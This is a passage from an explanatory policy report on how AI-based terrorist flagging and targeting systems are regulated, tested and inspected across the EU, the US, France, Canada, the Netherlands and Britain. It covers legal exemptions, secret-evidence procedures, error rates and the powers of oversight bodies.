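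When a state won't disclose its evidence openly, it may offer a substitute, the simplest being an unclassified *summary*. If the trader reads that an agency is worried about his weekly trips to a border town, he can send invoices to explain them. But a summary describes only the evidence against one person, so it won't reveal that the training data contained no traders. If the agency has measured how often such flags prove correct, it could add that figure, usually without giving away much about its sources.

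A *special advocate* is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the affected person in closed hearings. Britain and Canada use them. In Britain, an advocate who has seen the secret material generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the client. Without it, an advocate who finds the SIM swaps in the file can't ask the trader when he bought his phone. Britain's highest court eased this problem in 2009 by ruling that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. In *Kashem*, Fisher accepted that cleared lawyers could see classified evidence in suitable cases, but nothing in the record showed that any plaintiff's lawyer had clearance.

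Of these substitutes, special advocates have the best chance of exposing a bad dataset. They can ask how many confirmed couriers the software learned from, who was in the test group and what the error rate was. If nobody measured the error rate, a judge can see the problem without training in statistics. But advocates need a security-cleared technical expert and access to records beyond the client's file, some of which the supplier may hold. Even then, the answers may stay in a secret judgment, so the next person the system flags won't learn of them.

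The UN *ombudsperson* reviews requests for removal from the Security Council's sanctions list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda. People on the list have their assets frozen and are banned from travelling. The ombudsperson gathers information from governments, speaks to the person and makes a recommendation. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the matter to the Security Council. This gives the ombudsperson considerable power, but they are not a judge, and governments choose which secrets to share with them. Just Security warns that states can also bypass the ombudsperson by exchanging their own watchlists, which offer no meaningful remedy to the people on them.

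| Substitute | Mistakes it can correct | Could it expose unrepresentative data? | Could it expose an unknown error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Those the person recognises from a short description | Only if it describes the training cases | Only if the agency adds the rate, or admits it has none |
| Special advocate | Contradictions and gaps in the secret file | Yes, with test records and a technical expert | Yes, at least to the judge |
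| UN ombudsperson | Weak or outdated grounds for a listing | Unlikely, since states choose what to share | Unlikely, since each review concerns one listing |

Adding up the results of individual challenges would not give the missing rate either. If a system flags 1,000 people, 100 of them challenge it and 60 prove they are innocent, its flags look wrong 60 percent of the time. But innocent people may be more likely to challenge a flag, and many of them may not know they were flagged or be able to afford a lawyer. Depending on how many of the other 900 are innocent, the true share of wrong flags could be anywhere from 6 to 96 percent.

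## What do laws and policies require, and what do they exempt?

A person can challenge a flag only after an agency has produced it, but lawmakers can require the agency to check its data, test the software and train its reviewers before it flags anyone. Several laws and policies now set such requirements for AI, although many of them exempt national security or defence, where most of the systems that flag suspected terrorists operate.

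### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed requirements. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including software that police use to profile people in criminal investigations, software that border agencies use to assess whether a traveller is a security risk, and face recognition that identifies people at a distance.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act doesn't specify how representative the data must be. The data must also suit the people and setting the developer intends the system for, and the developer must look for gaps and biases. The developer of a system like SKYNET could have added traders' and journalists' phones to the data on innocent people, but could not have made seven known couriers representative of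 undiscovered ones.

Under Article 13, the developer must make the system clear enough for the agency to interpret its output. The instructions for the agency must state the system's accuracy, the known conditions that affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The article doesn't fix one measure of accuracy, so a developer could report 99.9 percent for the airport software described earlier, even though 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. The person flagged has a separate right, under Article 86, to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, but national or EU law can restrict that right.

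Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. For face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Police and border agencies are exempt from the two-person check if EU or national law considers it disproportionate for them. They enter their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's register that the public can't see. The Act generally bans police from scanning faces live in public places, but national law can allow it to prevent a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack. A judge or independent authority must approve the scan beforehand, though in urgent cases police can start scanning first if they request approval within 24 hours.

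Another ban covers predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. A score based only on phone habits comes close to fitting this description. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The largest exception is in Article 2, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If border police and an intelligence service share the same passenger-scoring software, the software is no longer used exclusively for national security, so the Act applies. If the intelligence service instead runs its own software and gives the police only a list of names, that software is exempt, and the police have no AI system to which Articles 10, 13 and 14 could apply.

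Articles 10, 13 and 14 don't yet bind anyone. The bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, but an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for policing and borders to December 2, 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, one reason was the lack of technical standards developers could use to comply. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

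### A treaty with a wider exemption

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must adopt transparency and oversight measures suited to the risk. They must also ensure that, if a system could significantly affect human rights, affected people can get enough information to contest its use. The United States and Israel were among the first to sign, though signing alone doesn't bind a country to the treaty's rules.

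The treaty doesn't cover national defence. Members also don't have to apply it to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests. The AI Act excludes a system only if it serves such purposes *exclusively*. The treaty has no such limit, so a government could more easily exempt software that police and intelligence services share under the treaty. The exempt activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions, but this condition doesn't require anyone to test the data.

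### American rules that a president can withdraw

For about 19 months, the United States had rules, at least on paper, for the uses the European texts leave out. President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024 with a framework for AI in national security agencies. The framework banned some uses and set minimum practices for others it classed as high-impact, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC.

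One high-impact use was classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist to inform decisions about that person's safety, liberty or immigration status. Before using AI for this, an agency had to assess whether the data were suitable, test the system in realistic conditions and take steps against automation bias. Its chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It does not list high-impact uses or set minimum practices for classifying someone as a terrorist. Some of this detail may come in a classified annex or a separate policy for national security systems,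 both of which Trump ordered to be completed within 90 days.

The administration argues that earlier governments "imposed undue bureaucracy" while rivals kept deploying AI with little regard for human oversight, and it expects AI to make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. EPIC replies that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. It also objects to a passage about the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States, including the foreign students whose visas the government has revoked.

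The main rule for weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that a person can meet this requirement without controlling the weapon manually, by assessing an area and deciding to deploy a weapon that may then operate on its own. Senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days.

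The directive requires high-level review for a drone that chooses its own target. It covers only weapons, so it sets no comparable rules for software that just recommends targets to a human, such as Maven, even if the software proposes 500 a day. The boundary is also disputed. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until September 3, 2026 to update the directive, which dates from 2012 and was last changed in January 2023.

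### When the limits are in a contract

Where the law sets few limits, a supplier can try to set its own. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give up safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. According to Just Security, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

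The government has a reasonable objection to such clauses. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no say over a company that decides which lawful operations to support. A supplier might also get soldiers killed by switching off a system during a battle. The June memorandum therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system on which their missions depend.

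Critics of the government can argue that "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and the law has few specific requirements for AI in national security. But Anthropic's two safeguards wouldn't have filled most of that gap. If Claude summarised reports on a trader in Pakistan and an officer approved a strike on him, neither safeguard would apply, because the weapon would not be fully autonomous and the surveillance would not be domestic. Contract limits also last only as long as the contract, and the Pentagon later ran Grok inside Maven where it had used Claude.

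### What Congress proposed

Both chambers of Congress included rules on military AI in their versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Section 1647 of the Senate version covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise the system, intervene and stop it, which the bill calls "ultimate human responsibility". The Pentagon would sort systems into two tiers by risk, test them in realistic conditions and keep a database of failures. Liang adds that systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, which an investigator could use to reconstruct a strike.

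Section 1653 would require a clear human chain of command for every use of force. According to Just Security, the Senate text would also ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, and it drops a waiver that an earlier proposal allowed.

The House's section 1524 would instead have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said that planning a strike used to involve many people with different expertise, who checked one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow. Bill Bender, a retired general, also favoured oversight but warned that Congress might be slow to loosen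 the controls as the technology improves.

The House provision covers more of the planning process, but the Senate provision specifies the Pentagon's duties in much more detail. Neither would guarantee a useful review. Just Security notes that the Senate proposals don't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, and are better designed to detect technical failures than harm to civilians. If Maven correctly detects a van and soldiers wrongly decide that the men inside are fighters, as may have happened near Baghdadi's compound, the database of failures might not include the error. Liang reports that the Pentagon office that would oversee the testing also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

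None of these provisions was law in early December 2026. By mid-October, the House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. It provides for a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the chambers, but both chambers must still pass a bill before it goes to the president.

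The table compares these rules. Of those already adopted, only the AI Act explicitly requires representative data.

| Rule | Data | Transparency | Human oversight | What it leaves out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | "Sufficiently representative" | Accuracy and limits, disclosed to the agency | Reviewers can override; two confirm face matches | Military and national security; some police duties | Apply to policing and borders from December 2, 2027 |
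| Council of Europe treaty | No specific test | Enough information to contest a system's use | Suited to the risk | Defence; national security interests | Open for signature since 2024 |
| US framework of 2024 | Suitable for the purpose | Internal risk assessments | Trained staff; steps against automation bias | Uses covered by a waiver | Rescinded |
| US memorandum of 2026 | No specific test | Partly in a classified annex | Commanders stay accountable | Minimum practices for terrorist classification | In force |
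| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Auditable sources | Clear to relevant personnel | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Software that only recommends targets | Update ordered in June |
| Senate sections 1647 and 1653 | Records of target-selection data | Database of failures | Power to supervise and stop | Time and information needed for review | Not law |
| House section 1524 | Left to the Pentagon | Systems must be auditable and traceable | Identified human commanders | Most details | Not law |

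### Human rights law has no blanket exemption

An agency exempt from all these AI rules is still subject to human rights law. Governments may restrict rights such as privacy and free expression to protect national security, but a restriction has to pass three tests. *Legality* requires a public law clear enough for people to foresee how it may affect them. *Necessity* requires that the measure serve a legitimate aim that a milder measure wouldn't achieve. *Proportionality* requires that the harm not be excessive compared with the benefit.

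The last two tests depend on facts about the software. An error rate that is tolerable for a few questions at an airport may be far too high for a flight ban, and a government that has never measured the rate can't show that a ban is proportionate. But the tests set no maximum error rate and no method for checking an agency's data. They also have little effect unless somebody can bring a case, and secrecy often prevents that.

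### In case of doubt, a civilian

In armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, but they may not target civilians unless those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty. Since 2023, however, the Pentagon has instructed commanders in its law of war manual to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

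Neither rule states how much doubt is too much. Britain, which has joined the treaty, declared that the presumption applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment. Under any reading, nobody may attack someone based only on a flag that is right 0.9 percent of the time. It is less clear how the rules apply to Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent. Requiring a 90 percent chance that a target is not a civilian means accepting about 100 civilians in every 1,000 people attacked, while requiring 99 percent means accepting about ten.

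The rule also applies to each person individually, so an average error rate can't establish whether a particular man is a fighter. An officer has to look for information about him that could remove or increase the doubt. The Lavender reviewers who reportedly checked only a target's sex presumed that every man on the list was a fighter, which is the opposite of what the rule requires.

The presumption that a person is a civilian when there is doubt may not apply to the Pentagon's count of the dead, which uses a "more likely than not" test. On most readings of the presumption, a 40 percent chance that a man is a civilian is enough doubt to protect him before a strike, but if the strike kills him, he may not be counted as a civilian.

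### Which law applies to the boats?

The doubt rule matters only where the law of armed conflict applies, and governments and lawyers also disagree about where it applies. In October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, some of which it had designated as terrorist organisations. On that view, the military may kill the people it calls "narcoterrorists" on suspected drug boats because they belong to the enemy.

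Just Security argues instead that these strikes took place outside any armed conflict and that human rights law governs them. It says they have killed more than 200 people in the Pacific and the Caribbean, all of them civilians. Under human rights law, a state may use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life, and using it to stop drug smuggling doesn't meet that condition.

An armed conflict with a non-state group normally requires an organised armed group and prolonged fighting between it and the state. Smuggling cocaine by speedboat meets neither condition, even though the drugs later kill people, so the administration's argument is weak on this point. Whether an armed conflict exists also determines what an AI output could prove. Accurate identification is central if a state may kill members of a group, but if it may kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, correctly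 identifying someone as a smuggler would not justify a strike.

### What the United Nations has required

UN bodies have given states firmer orders to build screening systems than to test them. In a binding 2017 resolution, the Security Council required all member states to develop the ability to analyse airline booking data, to keep watchlists of known and suspected terrorists, and to collect biometric data. States must do so in line with human rights law, but the resolution sets no standard for error rates or representative data.

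Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur, issued a position paper on AI in 2025 and a paper on face recognition in 2026. A special rapporteur can investigate and recommend but can't bind a state. The General Assembly's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy isn't binding either, because it is a political commitment rather than a treaty. A government may face criticism for ignoring the rapporteur's recommendations or the Strategy, but the Security Council obliges it to keep a watchlist.

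### Should national security be exempt?

The AI Act exempts national security partly because the EU's treaties leave that area to the member states, so the Act could hardly have covered their intelligence services. Each country's parliament could still write such rules itself.

Secrecy is a better reason for an exemption, because couriers could learn what to avoid from a public register of systems and detailed notices to everyone flagged, making an effective method useless. But an agency can test software without publishing the results. The AI Act already lets police register their systems out of public view, and an intelligence service could likewise report its error rates confidentially to an inspector with security clearance.

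Defenders of exemptions also worry about delay. In a January 2026 strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". An agency that learns of an attack planned for tomorrow can't spend six months testing a program that might find the attackers. A waiver would deal with this case, and Directive 3000.09 has one for urgent military needs. But passenger screening and watchlists run for years, which leaves enough time to test them.

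A third argument is that intelligence law already controls these agencies. In Britain, a judge must normally approve a warrant before an agency intercepts someone's communications. Such laws can be strict, but they mostly govern how an agency collects data. A judge could properly approve the collection of millions of phone records without learning that the agency would search them with a model trained on seven couriers. The German ruling on police databases shows that the law can also limit analysis.

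Tougher rules wouldn't give an agency representative data on terrorists it hasn't discovered. If the law required such data, the agency would have to give up the software or pretend to comply. A workable rule would have to let the agency admit the gap, and would have to restrict what the agency does with the software's flags.

Critics reply that the exemptions apply where mistakes do the most damage. Under the AI Act, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its developer will have to examine the data for bias and enable a person to override the result. The Act imposes no such requirements on software that an intelligence service uses exclusively to name suspected terrorists, although a mistake could lead to someone losing their freedom rather than a job interview. This comparison doesn't prove that exempt systems make more errors, since nobody has published error rates for comparable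 exempt and regulated systems. But secrecy and urgency aren't reasons for an agency to run a system for five years without testing it, because the agency can keep test results from the public and postpone a test when the need is urgent.

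## Who can inspect a secret system, and what have inspections found?

If an agency keeps its test results from the public, someone with a security clearance has to read them. In many democracies this is the job of a small oversight body, usually made up of judges, lawyers and a few engineers. Its inspectors can compare thousands of cases, while a court normally looks at one person's case.

Paperwork is easier to inspect than accuracy. For the phone-scoring software that flagged the spare-parts trader, an inspector could confirm in an afternoon that a minister signed the authorisation and an officer approved the flag. Both could be in order even if 99 flags in 100 are wrong. To check how often the flags are wrong, the inspection body needs the data, a saved copy of the model, a log of what reviewers decided and what investigators later learned, and someone on staff who can run the model. If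 the results are bad, it also needs the power to stop the software. Without that power, its main way to apply pressure is to publish its findings.

### Eleven scenarios out of twelve

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has inspected the evidence behind a passenger-screening system in unusual detail. NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* covers November 2020 to September 2021. It became public in November 2023, according to paNOW's *Spy watchdog calls for more information on border agency’s air traveller targeting* (2023).

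The border agency received data on 33.9 million incoming travellers in 2019–20. Officers selected some passengers by hand from flight lists, and software selected others using "scenarios", fixed combinations of indicators from booking and passport data, including age, sex and national origin. An officer then looked up each selected passenger in government databases and either took no further action or issued a "target", an instruction for airport staff to examine the passenger on arrival. The scenarios were rules written by staff, so they should have been easier to justify than the output of a neural network.

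The reviewers picked 12 scenarios and read the documents that were supposed to support them.

| Weakness | Scenarios affected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| No adequate justification for the indicators | 11 |
| Too little information to tell whether the indicators came from a representative sample | 11 |
| The agency could not find one or more of the documents it cited | 9 |
| Some of the information was more than five years old | 4 |
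| No sign that the indicators had ever gone together with a confirmed violation | 4 |

One scenario relied on speculation in a newspaper opinion piece. NSIRA warned that indicators drawn from a few cases may describe only the people officers happened to catch before. SKYNET's reliance on seven couriers had the same weakness. The one scenario that passed was based on many confirmed violations, so the standard could be met.

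An indicator may be useful even without a written justification. Staff had a great deal of intelligence to draw on, and some may have had good reasons that they never wrote down. But officers left even poorer records than the software. Canadian rules allow booking records to be used only against terrorism and serious transnational crime. Among 59 targets that officers chose themselves, the reviewers could clearly infer such an offence in only 29.

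### The comparison that nobody made

In many of the 12 scenarios, fewer than 5 percent of matching passengers faced enforcement action or provided useful intelligence. Officers cleared most matches without examining the passenger, so this share is not the positive predictive value. About a quarter of all targets produced a result, but the share ranged from 4.8 to 72.7 percent across the sampled scenarios. Many results concerned something other than what the scenario was designed to detect, so a scenario meant to detect terrorists could look successful because officers found undeclared goods.

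To judge these numbers, the agency needed to know how often examining passengers at random would produce a result. A scenario with a 4.8 percent success rate would be almost worthless if random examinations produced a result 4 percent of the time, but 48 times better than chance if they did so 0.1 percent of the time. Officers already examined some passengers at random, but the agency didn't track the results, so it couldn't make this comparison.

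The agency also didn't collect demographic data on the passengers it selected. NSIRA found that the national security scenarios focused disproportionately on one profile, which is redacted in the published version. It concluded that there was a risk of discrimination. NSIRA has a legal right to see nearly everything, but without demographic data it could not establish whether discrimination had occurred.

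In the government response that NSIRA published, the border agency agreed that its oversight could improve and promised to review its policies and training. The inspectors separately reviewed terrorism-related audits of charities by Canada's tax agency, and found no terrorism concerns in the final findings of five of the eight most recent audits. FIPA's *Spy watchdog flags risk of bias in Canada Revenue Agency audits* quotes their warning that "an undocumented process cannot support internal or external accountability". The tax agency said it tries to treat charities fairly and now documents its risk indicators.

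Neither review tested an AI tool. In October 2025 NSIRA announced its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). Its chair, Marie Deschamps, said the study would help guide later reviews and highlight "potential gaps or risks", CJME reported. That describes a survey of how agencies use AI, which could be valuable without measuring how often any particular tool is wrong. Agencies are also still adopting these tools. Canada's spy service planned to start piloting AI transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026).

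### How France separates the flag from the name

The Canadian reviewers arrived after the screening had taken place. In France, the National Commission for the Control of Intelligence Techniques (CNCTR) has a say before a system starts. Since 2015 French law has let intelligence services search communications metadata for behaviour that might reveal an unknown terrorist. Officials call this method "the algorithm". Jourda (2026), in *Avis*, a report for the Senate's law committee, describes the procedure as it stood in May 2026:

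1. An intelligence service proposes a pattern to search for. The commission takes part in the design work, which lasts about 18 months.
2. The commission gives its opinion, and the prime minister authorises the search for two months. Renewals last four months each.
3. A separate office under the prime minister, the GIC, runs the search on data from telecom networks. The intelligence service cannot see these data, and the law requires the immediate destruction of everything that triggers no alert.
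4. If someone's behaviour fits the pattern, the service learns that there has been a hit, but not whose data caused it.
5. To learn the person's identity, the service needs a second authorisation from the prime minister, again after the commission's opinion. It needs one for every hit.
6. The service has 60 days to use the data before it must destroy them. If it wants to tap the person's phone, it has to apply again under the ordinary rules.

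In France, the search produces anonymous hits, and the service needs a second authorisation to identify each person flagged. According to Jourda, this authorisation exists mainly to control the number of alerts and to prevent mass access to personal data if the algorithm malfunctions. For example, if a programming error made the search flag 40,000 people instead of 40, the service would still need permission to identify each of them.

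The procedure is less useful for checking whether an alert is correct. If the trader's phone triggered one, the commission could check that his travel and SIM swaps fit the pattern it had approved. But nobody would know who he was at that stage, so the commission could not find out that he sells spare parts. Evidence that might clear him would become available only after the service had his name.

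The commission also asks whether a search is worth running. Its president, Vincent Mazauric, told a closed hearing in September 2025 that a search that is too broad threatens people's freedom, while one that is too narrow may be unnecessary (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 94*, 2025). He asked whether a service really needs an algorithm that produces one alert every six months.

France has deployed eight algorithms since 2017, and six were running in May 2026. That month, parliament's intelligence delegation reported that not all of them had produced the expected results, but said it was too early to draw firm conclusions. This is a rare public admission about how well such systems work, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The commission should be able to calculate at least a partial one, because the service must request each identity separately, which leaves a file for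 every identified hit. Inspectors could count how many of those hits led to a real threat.

Measuring what the algorithms miss would be much harder. Destroying the data that trigger no alert protects millions of people's privacy, but it also prevents inspectors from running an improved algorithm on last year's traffic to see whom the old one missed. The commission would have to run such tests while the data were still passing through the system.

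In 2026 the government proposed extending the method to organised crime and letting it read full web addresses, which can reveal what a person has been looking at. The Constitutional Council had struck down earlier versions of both measures in June 2025. According to its published commentary, Parliament itself had to limit the data and could not rely on the commission's supervision alone. Molac, Bataille and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n°364*, objected that the government was extending the method "without any evaluation", but nobody moved their amendment in the chamber. The version of the clause considered by the Senate committee would have given the commission 30 to 45 days to examine a new algorithm, instead of 72 hours, and given inspectors direct access to all the data an algorithm uses. The president signed the final text, *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), after another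 review by the Constitutional Council.

### Judges, engineers and a phone programme that found little

The Netherlands splits oversight between two bodies. The TIB decides beforehand whether an intelligence agency may use an intrusive power, and its refusal is binding. The CTIVD inspects afterwards and handles complaints. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the CTIVD ordered the intelligence agencies to destroy five bulk datasets, which mostly covered people of no interest to the agencies. Canadian inspectors can only recommend such a step.

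Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is also responsible for both approval and inspection. After a minister signs a surveillance warrant, a judge working under the commissioner must normally approve it. A Technology Advisory Panel of outside experts advises the commissioner on how new techniques affect privacy, but such general advice is not a test of a particular agency's model.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can't block a programme, but it has examined whether one worked. In 2014 it reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The board had classified case files, so it could check claims of success that outsiders could not. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Two of the five members opposed ending the programme, partly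 because it might prove useful in a future emergency even if it had not done so yet. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

| Body | What it can see | Technical knowledge | Can it stop a system? | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK commissioner | Whatever inspectors require from the agencies | Advisory panel of experts | Judges can refuse warrants | Annual report; the prime minister may remove passages |
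| Dutch TIB and CTIVD | TIB sees requests; CTIVD has direct access to agencies' systems | A technical expert has sat on the TIB | TIB can refuse; CTIVD can in some cases | Public reports, with secret annexes |
| France's CNCTR | Algorithms, their settings and identified hits | Engineers among 14 case officers | A negative opinion normally sends the case to the highest administrative court | Annual report; detailed doctrine is secret |
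| Canada's NSIRA | All agency information except cabinet secrets | In-house technology staff | No | Redacted reviews and special reports to Parliament |
| US oversight board | Agency records, including classified ones | A computer scientist was a member until January 2025 | No | Unclassified reports |

Some French opposition MPs proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to make the commission's opinion binding on the prime minister. The existing rule already comes close to this, because if the prime minister overrides a negative opinion, the highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, normally has to rule before the surveillance can begin.

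### Fourteen people and 100,000 requests

Even inspectors with strong powers can run out of time. Mazauric told the French MPs that 14 case officers handle about 100,000 surveillance requests a year and carry out 120 to 130 inspections, and that they would soon reach their limit. If each officer works 220 days of seven and a half hours, that leaves about 14 minutes per request, with no time set aside for inspections. Many requests are routine, and the full commission discusses new algorithms, so the average is a poor guide to the time spent on the hardest cases. But with so little time available, a careful test of one model would quickly use up the staff's hours.

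The commission had 22 staff and nine members in 2025. According to Theatrum Belli's *La transformation du renseignement face aux ruptures du monde*, France's specialised intelligence services had 16,150 employees in 2024, more than 700 for each of the commission's 22 staff.

In 2025 the commission gave 447 negative opinions, 0.4 percent of the total, down from 2 percent in 2016 (CNCTR, 2025). Critics can take this as a sign that the commission approves requests with little scrutiny, while the commission can reply that the services have learned what it will accept and no longer ask for the rest. An outsider couldn't tell which explanation is right from the rate alone and would have to examine a sample of approved requests.

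Taking part in the design of an algorithm has a similar drawback. The commission's staff probably understand a French algorithm much better than inspectors who first see it a year later. But if the settings turn out to be poor, the staff will be judging a system they helped to build.

### What inspectors are not shown

Inspectors can miss serious problems if they don't know where to look. In February 2019 the British security service, MI5, told the commissioner about serious problems in how it stored and deleted intercepted data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that there had been serious failings since late 2014. Inspectors had visited MI5 during those years, and judges had approved warrants on the understanding that the safeguards worked, but the oversight system exposed the problems only after MI5 reported them.

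The Canadian passenger review also relied on the agency under inspection for information. NSIRA made requests and received briefings, then checked what officials said against files and a live demonstration. That is more reliable than a briefing alone, but it doesn't show how the software behaves on other days or what was in records that someone chose not to keep.

Direct access helps only if the data are in one place. In France, the GIC holds the recordings from ordinary phone taps, but material collected by breaking into phones and computers is spread across the services that collect it. Use of this technique grew 136 percent between 2020 and 2024. Mazauric said the French president had agreed in late 2023 to a central system that would let the commission inspect this material too.

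National borders limit what inspectors can see. When Canadian officers suspect that a passenger is a security threat, they must ask US border authorities for information. A Canadian inspector can read the American answer in the file but has no power to examine the database it came from or ask how many people it lists by mistake. Rahinah Ibrahim's mistaken entry would have looked like independent confirmation of the officers' suspicion. The contents page of CNCTR's *Rapport annuel* for an earlier year also lists exchanges with foreign services as an area where French law needs to change to meet European court rulings.

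Private suppliers create a similar gap. The law gives NSIRA access to information "held by reviewed departments and agencies", so NSIRA may be unable to obtain test results that exist only on a company's servers. The department or agency buying the software could fix this by requiring the company to hand over the results or open its records to inspectors as a condition of the purchase, since it will have much less bargaining power afterward.

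### Inspectors who can be dismissed

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the US oversight board, among them Edward Felten, a computer scientist. One seat was already empty, so the board was left with one member, two short of the quorum it needs to start new investigations or issue reports as a board. Felten and another dismissed member sued. A district court ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling that July.

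The administration argues that the president must be able to choose who sits on the board because it belongs to the executive branch. That may be good constitutional law, but it means the board can inspect the president's agencies only as long as the president tolerates it. In Britain, by contrast, removing the commissioner normally takes a vote of both houses of Parliament.

### Do the agencies' own lawyers do this already?

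Agencies often reply that outside inspection duplicates work by their own lawyers, compliance officers and inspectors general. They have a point about scale, since a commission of 22 people can't supervise 16,150 others day to day. Mazauric called the services' own respect for the law the first guarantee of people's rights. Internal staff also know the systems, already have clearance and can object before anything goes wrong.

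The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the TSA had no way to measure whether Quiet Skies worked. But American inspectors general are no safer from dismissal than the oversight board's members. Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those for the Pentagon and the State Department.

Canada is the most direct test of the agencies' reply, because its border agency had internal controls. Staff reviewed each scenario's legal and human rights implications when they activated it and regularly afterwards. Eleven of the 12 scenarios that NSIRA sampled had gone through this process without an adequate justification. The reviewers apparently had no clear definition of discrimination. They also looked at scenarios one at a time, so they could easily miss that the national security scenarios together concentrated on one kind of passenger.

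## What would make an AI-based justification checkable?

Canada's inspectors had a legal right to see nearly everything, but they could not examine documents the border agency had lost or numbers it had never collected. The agency itself has to record the evidence that a later check will need. It can do so when it tests the software, when an official decides a case, and when it follows up on the decision.

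### A test report with a pass mark

Officials often act on AI flags whose reliability nobody has measured. Independent testers can prevent this by measuring the software's errors before an agency uses it. Their report should give the false positive rate and the sensitivity at the threshold the agency will use, with the uncertainty of each figure, for every group likely to be affected.

British tests of police face recognition come fairly close to this. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) evaluated live cameras, searches of stored images and checks started by an officer for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. According to Computer Weekly, the laboratory found that at one setting the live system would falsely match one person in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. In a crowd of 60,000 people not on the watchlist, that would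 mean about ten false matches with the larger list and one with the smaller, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the size of the watchlist. At lower thresholds, Black subjects had significantly more false matches than Asian or white subjects.

Separate figures for each group require many more cases. To show a false positive rate below 0.1 percent for each of eight groups, an agency needs about 24,000 innocent cases without a false alarm, compared with 3,000 for a single overall rate. Tests can also be inconclusive. In 2023 Amsterdam piloted software that selected welfare applications for investigation, and the city could not determine whether the model discriminated, according to openresearch.amsterdam. If the test is inconclusive for a group, an accurate report would list that group's result as "unknown".

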